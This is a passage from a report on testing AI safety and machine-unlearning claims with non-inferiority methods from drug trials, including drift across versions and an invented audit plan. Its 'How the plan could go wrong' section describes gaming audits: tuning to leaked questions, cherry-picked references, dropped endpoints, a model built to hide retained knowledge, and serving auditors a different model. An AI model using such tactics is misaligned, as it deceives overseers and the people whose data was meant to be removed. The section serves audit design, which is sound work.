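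A developer who tests the updated model directly doesn't have to show that it is similar to the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a separate card for an October update of two existing models, with its own sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and deception. Rerunning automated tests like these will often take less work than arguing convincingly that the old results still apply.

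### Drift over many versions

A series of non-inferiority tests can miss a large decline if each version serves as the reference for the next. If each version may be 1 percentage point worse than the last, a harmful-response rate of 2% could rise to 12% after ten versions without any single comparison exceeding its margin. With a relative margin of 1.25, the rate could become more than nine times as high.

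In drug trials, biocreep occurs when a slightly inferior drug passes its trial, becomes the standard treatment and then serves as the comparator for the next drug. Concern about biocreep among members of the US Congress prompted a government study of how the FDA had used such trials.

Ten versions in a row will almost never pass if each is worse by the full margin, because each has only a 5% chance. But versions that are each worse by most of the margin can pass easily. Suppose the margin is 1 point, the standard error is 0.1 and each version is truly 0.7 points worse than the one before. Each then passes 91% of the time. If every comparison uses new prompts, all ten pass 40% of the time, and the tenth is 7 points worse than the original. Larger tests make such versions even more likely to pass.

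Drift is less of a problem if later versions improve as often as they get worse. But a developer can't rely on this, because changes that make a model more helpful or more capable may shift its harmful-response rate in the same direction each time.

System cards often compare a model with its recent relatives. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards as comparably robust to Fable 5.1's. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but now allows some vulnerability discovery. Anthropic disclosed this deliberate change, but someone who read only the Opus 5.5 comparison would not learn of it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment-risk update in the next card as a "delta", a change from an earlier assessment.

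Comparing every version with the same fixed reference, as regulators do for generic drugs, keeps small changes from adding up. If the margin is 1 point, the tenth version may be at most 1 point worse than the original. This takes little extra testing if the prompts and grading rules have not changed, because the tester can reuse the reference's stored responses. Otherwise she has to run the reference again, so the developer must keep it in working order. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful for finding when a change occurred.

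A fixed limit on the rate itself also prevents drift. Anthropic's capability thresholds for biological weapons serve a similar purpose because they don't change when a new model appears. Applying them takes judgment, however.

The EU Code does not clearly prevent a provider from using one exempted model as the reference for the next. A reference released after July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment, but it is unclear whether a model that used the exemptions meets this requirement. If it does, a provider could compare each new model with the previous one and never return to a model that outsiders examined. The AI Office could prevent this by accepting as references only models that went through the assessment without exemptions.

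### When an old reference is the wrong one

The main objection to a fixed reference is that more capable models create new dangers. An early chatbot could describe a cyberattack, but a recent agent may be able to carry one out. Prompts chosen to expose the chatbot's faults may not reveal the agent's new dangers.

The endpoint can become outdated too. Suppose an old and a new model both give harmful responses to 2% of requests for help with hacking. Experts find that 5% of the old model's harmful responses would work, compared with 60% of the new model's. The models are equal on the original endpoint, but the new one gives working help on 1.2% of requests, compared with 0.1% for the old one.

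These are reasons to change the tests, which the developer can do without changing the reference. Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats. After such an update, old scores are no longer comparable, but the tester can run the old model on the new prompts. If the old model cannot attempt the dangerous task, its rate will be close to zero and the new model will fail the comparison. It should fail, because it is more dangerous in that respect. The developer then has to show by other means that the risk is acceptable.

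Under the EU Code, a new model with a materially different risk scenario does not qualify as similarly safe either. The condition on scores also rules out many flagship models. Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its card, so Mythos 5.1 could not serve as its reference for cyber risk unless the increases were minor. The provision is better suited to smaller models such as Sonnet 5.

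New prompts have to be fair to both models. If testers collect prompts that broke the old model, and the developer then trains the new model to resist them, the new model will look safer than it is. If testers instead attack only the new model and keep the prompts that succeed, it will look more dangerous than it is. Testers should spend the same effort attacking each model and count the successes, or draw prompts from a source that favors neither.

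Eventually the old model may be so limited that every comparison with it fails and the result no longer helps anyone decide. The developer can then adopt a newer reference, provided that it passes a full assessment of its own. She should publish how the new reference compares with the old one, so that the switch does not hide the drift up to that point.

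## A complete test plan for an unlearning claim

This example and its numbers are invented. A company fine-tuned an open language model on the support records of 20,000 customers. Later, 400 of them asked the company to delete their data, and it used an unlearning method to remove their records from the model. The records entered the model only during fine-tuning, so the company can build true reference models by fine-tuning the same base model on the other 19,600 customers' records.

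### The claim in one sentence

The company would like to say that its model has forgotten the 400 customers. A version that a test can refute is longer:

> We compare the unlearned models with models fine-tuned by the same recipe without the 400 customers' records. On 2,000 sealed questions about those customers, the two groups' mean probabilities of the right answer are within 0.05 of each other, both before and after further fine-tuning on a tenth of the records. Their accuracies on ordinary support questions are within 0.02. If any part of this claim is false, the chance that we declare it true is at most 5%.

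A mean probability of 0.14 means that a user who asks 100 of these questions gets about 14 right answers. The margin of 0.05 allows five more, which the company's privacy officer considers the most the company can tolerate. The margin is also about a tenth of the gap between the original model and the reference, but under the draft of EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), that fraction alone wouldn't justify it, because a drug's large effect doesn't make a large loss of effect acceptable.

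The further fine-tuning checks whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, as in the relearning experiments described earlier. Accuracy on ordinary questions shows whether the model lost its knowledge of the customers because its performance degraded overall.

The company also declares a narrower claim, which leaves out the further fine-tuning. It tests this claim first and tests the full claim only if the narrow one passes. Because the order is fixed, the company can test each claim at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. If the narrow claim is false, the company can wrongly pass the full claim only after wrongly passing the narrow one.

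### What the company fixes in advance

Before anyone scores a model, the company writes down:

- the reference recipe, including the base model, batch size, number of passes and ten random seeds, since Ribero and colleagues found that a different batch size alone can make a properly retrained model fail
- the number of runs (ten original models, each then unlearned, and ten reference models) and the rule for excluding a run that goes wrong
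- the endpoints, their margins and the scoring code
- the further fine-tuning: which tenth of the records, in what format, at what learning rate and for how many steps
- the seed of the unlearned model that it will release
- what it will conclude from each possible result.

The details of the further fine-tuning can greatly affect the result. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained an unlearned model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. A company that chose the number of steps after seeing these results could pick 200 to make the unlearning look more effective.

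Naming the release seed matters because the method can pass on average while some of its models fail. If unlearned models average 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.03, about one in six of them will score above 0.19, more than 0.05 above a reference average of 0.14.

The company deposits the plan in a public registry that records the date. It can still change the plan, as long as readers can see the changes. Singh froze the protocol for the audit of compression claims before running the analyses and published later deviations as dated amendments. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, also froze a table of what they would conclude from each outcome. When one outcome went against their own pass marks, the table required them to abandon those marks.

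### Who holds the questions

An outside auditor should write the 2,000 test questions and keep them from the company until the models are final. If the company can't hire one, a team with no part in the unlearning can do it. The developers get a separate set of questions for their own testing. The auditor publishes a cryptographic hash of the question file so she can later prove that she didn't alter the questions. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.

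An unlearning test must include questions worded differently from those used in training. Yang and Yeung trained small language models on made-up facts, removed some of the facts by various methods, and compared the results with models that had never learned them. Many unlearned models looked adequate on the training phrasings. On new paraphrases, however, their loss (negative log probability) on the forgotten answers averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts a model never learned, so they had retained much of the supposedly forgotten information.

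The auditor runs the models herself, under code names. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that people who know which patients got which treatment may let that knowledge influence whose results they include and which analysis they choose. An auditor who knows which model is which could be biased in the same way when she decides whether a crashed run counts. If she has to send the questions through the company's servers, they will be recorded in its logs, so she should not reuse them in a second test.

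### The original model must fail

Suppose only one in 20 of the test questions concerned the 400 customers, and all models did equally well on the rest. The original model's true lead of 0.48 over the reference would shrink to 0.024, so it would pass at a margin of 0.05 even though no records had been removed from it. More runs would not help, because they would only measure this smaller difference more precisely.

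Trialists call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. When a trial shows that one treatment is better than another, that result proves the trial can detect a difference. The FDA points out that a successful non-inferiority trial usually contains no such proof, because two treatments also look alike if neither worked. The best remedy is to add a third group that takes a placebo, but withholding an effective drug is often unethical. A model tester can run the original model through the whole test as the equivalent of a placebo group, without that ethical problem.

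The plan requires the original model to fail the test with its whole interval beyond 0.05. Failure alone is not enough, because a test with too few runs fails every model when its intervals are too wide to fit inside the margin. The original should do well on ordinary questions, so for accuracy on those the company uses a deliberately damaged model instead.

Yang and Yeung ran this control with sealed questions that they used only once. Their screen rejected the original model in all 45 combinations of model and seed. An earlier design could not have rejected any model because it ranked only four forgotten facts against four that the model had never seen. There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight facts rank lowest, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/70, or 0.014. With up to 20 candidate models to screen, the correction for multiple tests required a p-value of about 0.0025. The earlier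 design rejected none of 820 unlearned models. With 16 never-seen facts instead of four, the smallest possible p-value was 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498.

For some training examples, a test of outputs would pass a model that had unlearned nothing. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models to study what happens when retraining leaves out a single example. The deletions were real, but a membership inference attack missed many of them. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the deletion only when the researchers gave it internal activations that the classifier's output layer does not use.

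An original model that retains all the data is also easy to detect. Luo and colleagues show that a score can separate complete deletion from no deletion but still classify partial deletion as complete. The company therefore adds five models fine-tuned with a fifth of the 400 customers left in, which must also fail the test. If these models score as high on those customers as the original does, they should average about 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.24, which is 0.10 above the reference.

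### Two halves of the reference must pass

The second control compares the reference with itself. The company splits the ten reference runs into two groups of five and applies the equivalence test to them. The plan fixes the rule for the split in advance, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs in half and a company free to choose could nearly always find one that passes.

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, two halves pass about 95% of the time. If it were 0.05, they would almost never pass, and a perfect unlearning method would pass even the full test, with ten runs a side, only about 40% of the time. Meeting the margin would then require more runs. EMA considers it bad practice to choose a wider margin because it is achievable. The applicant should instead acknowledge that the trial cannot show what it set out to show.

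The control is harder to pass than the main test because it has half as many runs. After the further fine-tuning, the reference runs vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so two halves of them pass only about 55% of the time. If the control fails at that stage, testers should add more reference runs before abandoning the margin.

Yang and Yeung's initial pass marks show why the control is worth running. They set fixed limits on how much a model could lose of what it should keep, and on how far it could be from the original after relearning the forgotten facts. Only 3 of 820 unlearned models passed, but this was weak evidence against the methods, because the retrained reference passed in only one of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned all the facts it was supposed to keep, failed the retention limit in 41.

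### The verdict

The table gives the results for the invented case. The differences are the first model's score minus the second's.

| Comparison | Scores | 90% interval for the difference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reference | 0.62, 0.14 | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.05 | fails, as it must |
| A fifth of the customers left in, and reference | 0.24, 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.05 | fails, as it must |
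| Two halves of the reference | 0.145, 0.135 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.05 | passes, as it must |
| Unlearned and reference | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.05 | passes |
| The same, ordinary questions | 0.82, 0.83 | −0.018 to −0.002 | 0.02 | passes |
| The same, after further fine-tuning | 0.41, 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.05 | fails |

For the main comparison, the standard deviations are 0.03 for the unlearned models and 0.02 for the reference. With ten runs of each,

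SE = √(0.03²/10 + 0.02²/10) = 0.0114.

The critical value from the t distribution, with about 16 degrees of freedom, is 1.75, so the interval extends 0.02 on either side of the observed 0.02. A 95% interval, which EMA asks for in clinical trials, would run from −0.004 to 0.044 and would also pass. The model the company had named for release scored 0.17, and its interval against the ten references, 0.02 to 0.04, is also within the margin.

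After the further fine-tuning on the records of one tenth of the customers, the auditor scores the models on the other nine tenths. The standard deviations are now 0.05 and 0.03, the standard error is 0.018, and the entire interval lies beyond the margin. More runs would not make the claim pass, because the test has shown a difference at least four times as large as the company was prepared to accept.

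The reference model's score also rose, from 0.14 to 0.18, though the model had never seen any of these customers before. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed the same effect in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before the TOFU benchmark existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about them. Without a fine-tuned reference, the company would have counted the unlearned models' whole rise of 0.25 as recovered knowledge, when about 0.04 of it would have happened anyway.

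Comparing an unlearned model with a reference also reveals whether it relearns too little, like the slow relearners described earlier. In *UNO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, all the unlearned models trained on handwritten digits produced less of the forgotten class after a short relearning attack than a retrained model did.

The tests support the narrow claim that users asking about the 400 customers get at most five more right answers per 100 questions from the unlearned models than from models never trained on the records. They contradict the broader claim that the unlearned models behave like models never trained on those records, because a little further training brings back much of the information. The narrow claim is enough for the company to offer the model through a hosted service, but the company should not publish the weights, let customers fine-tune the model, or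 tell the 400 people that their data's influence is gone.

### How the plan could go wrong

If the developers had obtained the test questions and trained the models to give low probabilities on exactly those, the models would score near 0.14 on the sealed set and much higher on reworded versions. Methods that train on a loss tend to produce this gap even without cheating. Yang and Yeung's screen, which used new paraphrases, excluded 77 to 87% of the models that such methods produced. The report should give scores on the developers' questions, the sealed questions and a few hundred rewordings written after the models were final. A large gap between these scores is a sign of tuning, as is a model file dated after someone opened the questions.

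Dropping the relearning endpoint would turn the company's failure into a pass. Anyone who compares the report with the registered plan will see that the plan has three endpoints and the report only two. Without a registered plan, a reader can only notice that the report includes no relearning test. The company could also hide a failure by omitting a whole attempt, so it has to list every attempt, including the failed ones, as a maker of generic drugs does.

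A company could also report a single reference run, chosen for its score. The highest of ten reference runs would typically score about 0.17. Unlearned models averaging 0.20 should fail because they are 0.06 above the true reference average, but they are only 0.03 above this run. If the company calculates its uncertainty from the 2,000 questions alone, the interval for that difference may be as narrow as 0.02 to 0.04, and the models pass. A report with this fault gives no standard deviation or list of seeds for the reference.

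To pass the relearning endpoint, the company would have to widen the margin to about 0.27, just outside the interval. It would have no justification for that margin, since nobody would have said beforehand that 27 extra right answers per 100 questions were acceptable. EMA's draft "strongly" discourages defining or changing margins afterward, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data did not influence them.

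A margin set in advance by a formula can also be lax. After abandoning their fixed limits, Yang and Yeung based new ones on the variation between retrained models in each model family. Of 820 unlearned models, 38 passed, and 29 of those belonged to the family whose retrained models varied most. When they applied the tightest of these limits to all the models, only four passed.

Test scores can't reveal some kinds of cheating. Yang and Yeung built a model that retained all the knowledge it was supposed to forget, but subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of the forgotten answers' tokens just before choosing its output. In 12 of 45 cases, it passed every test that relied only on questions. A dishonest company could also serve the auditor one model and its customers another, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues mention that providers can game verification schemes based on planted backdoors. The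 auditor should therefore receive the weights, check that their hash matches that of the released file, and do the further fine-tuning herself.

### What the test costs

The plan requires 25 fine-tuning runs: ten originals, ten references and five models with a fifth of the customers left in. It also requires ten unlearning runs and 30 short relearning runs, ten each for the original, reference and unlearned models. If unlearning takes 5% of the compute of a fine-tuning run and relearning takes 1%, the whole plan takes about 26 times the compute of one fine-tuning run. If a fine-tuning run takes a day on four GPUs, the total is about 2,500 GPU-hours. Small models need far less. Ternovtsii and Bilak spent about 72 GPU-hours repeating training runs with new seeds for models with about 80 million parameters.

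A company that makes a claim only about its released model can use three reference runs, which are enough to expose a bad failure but too few to support the full claim reliably. With three runs, a model that truly matches the reference average passes about 75% of the time on the first endpoint, but only about 40% of the time after the further fine-tuning. An example of a bad failure would be a released model that scored 0.41 after relearning when the three references averaged 0.18. The interval for the difference would then run from 0.18 to 0.28.

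When the forget set comes from pretraining, even three reference runs are infeasible for a large model. Yang and Yeung used only models with at most 1.7 billion parameters because every case needed its own retrained reference model.

### When there is no retrained model

Many developers have only an original model and one unlearned model, so they can't show that the unlearned model matches a retrained one and should not claim that it does. *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable proxy for the reference and stating what it is. The substitutes for retraining described earlier, such as an old checkpoint or a smaller model trained both ways, can serve as proxies.

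The developer can also compare forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never saw. The invented company could write the same kinds of questions about 400 customers who joined after it had collected the training data. If the unlearned model does clearly better on the forgotten customers, it has kept some information about them, and the company doesn't need a retrained model to show this. If the model does about equally well on both groups, the company should still test for equivalence with a declared margin. Of the 322 models that passed Yang and Yeung's screen, only 28% were equivalent to the never-learned level under TOST.

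This comparison works only if the model could not have inferred the forgotten facts from the data it kept. In TOFU, a retrained model can partly guess the forgotten answers from the style of the others. Yang and Yeung measured its loss at about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, compared with about 8 nats on new questions. Their screen therefore rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three repetitions, and it would have rejected even a model that had forgotten properly. They prove that, under their assumptions, a method that relies on never-learned facts cannot reliably choose a good model if it cannot distinguish guessable facts from unguessable ones.

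The relearning test needs a stand-in too. The company can fine-tune the base model on the same tenth of the records and compare how much the two models' scores rise. The base model never trained on any customer's records, so it also lacks what the company's model learned from the other 19,600 customers, and that could explain a moderate gap. A gap as large as 0.23 would still be a strong reason to doubt that the records are gone.

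The developer can still run the control with the original model, and always should. The control with two halves of the reference is not possible, so nobody can say whether a properly retrained model would have passed. An honest report would then read: "The original model fails these tests and the unlearned model passes them. We have not compared the unlearned model with a model trained without the data."
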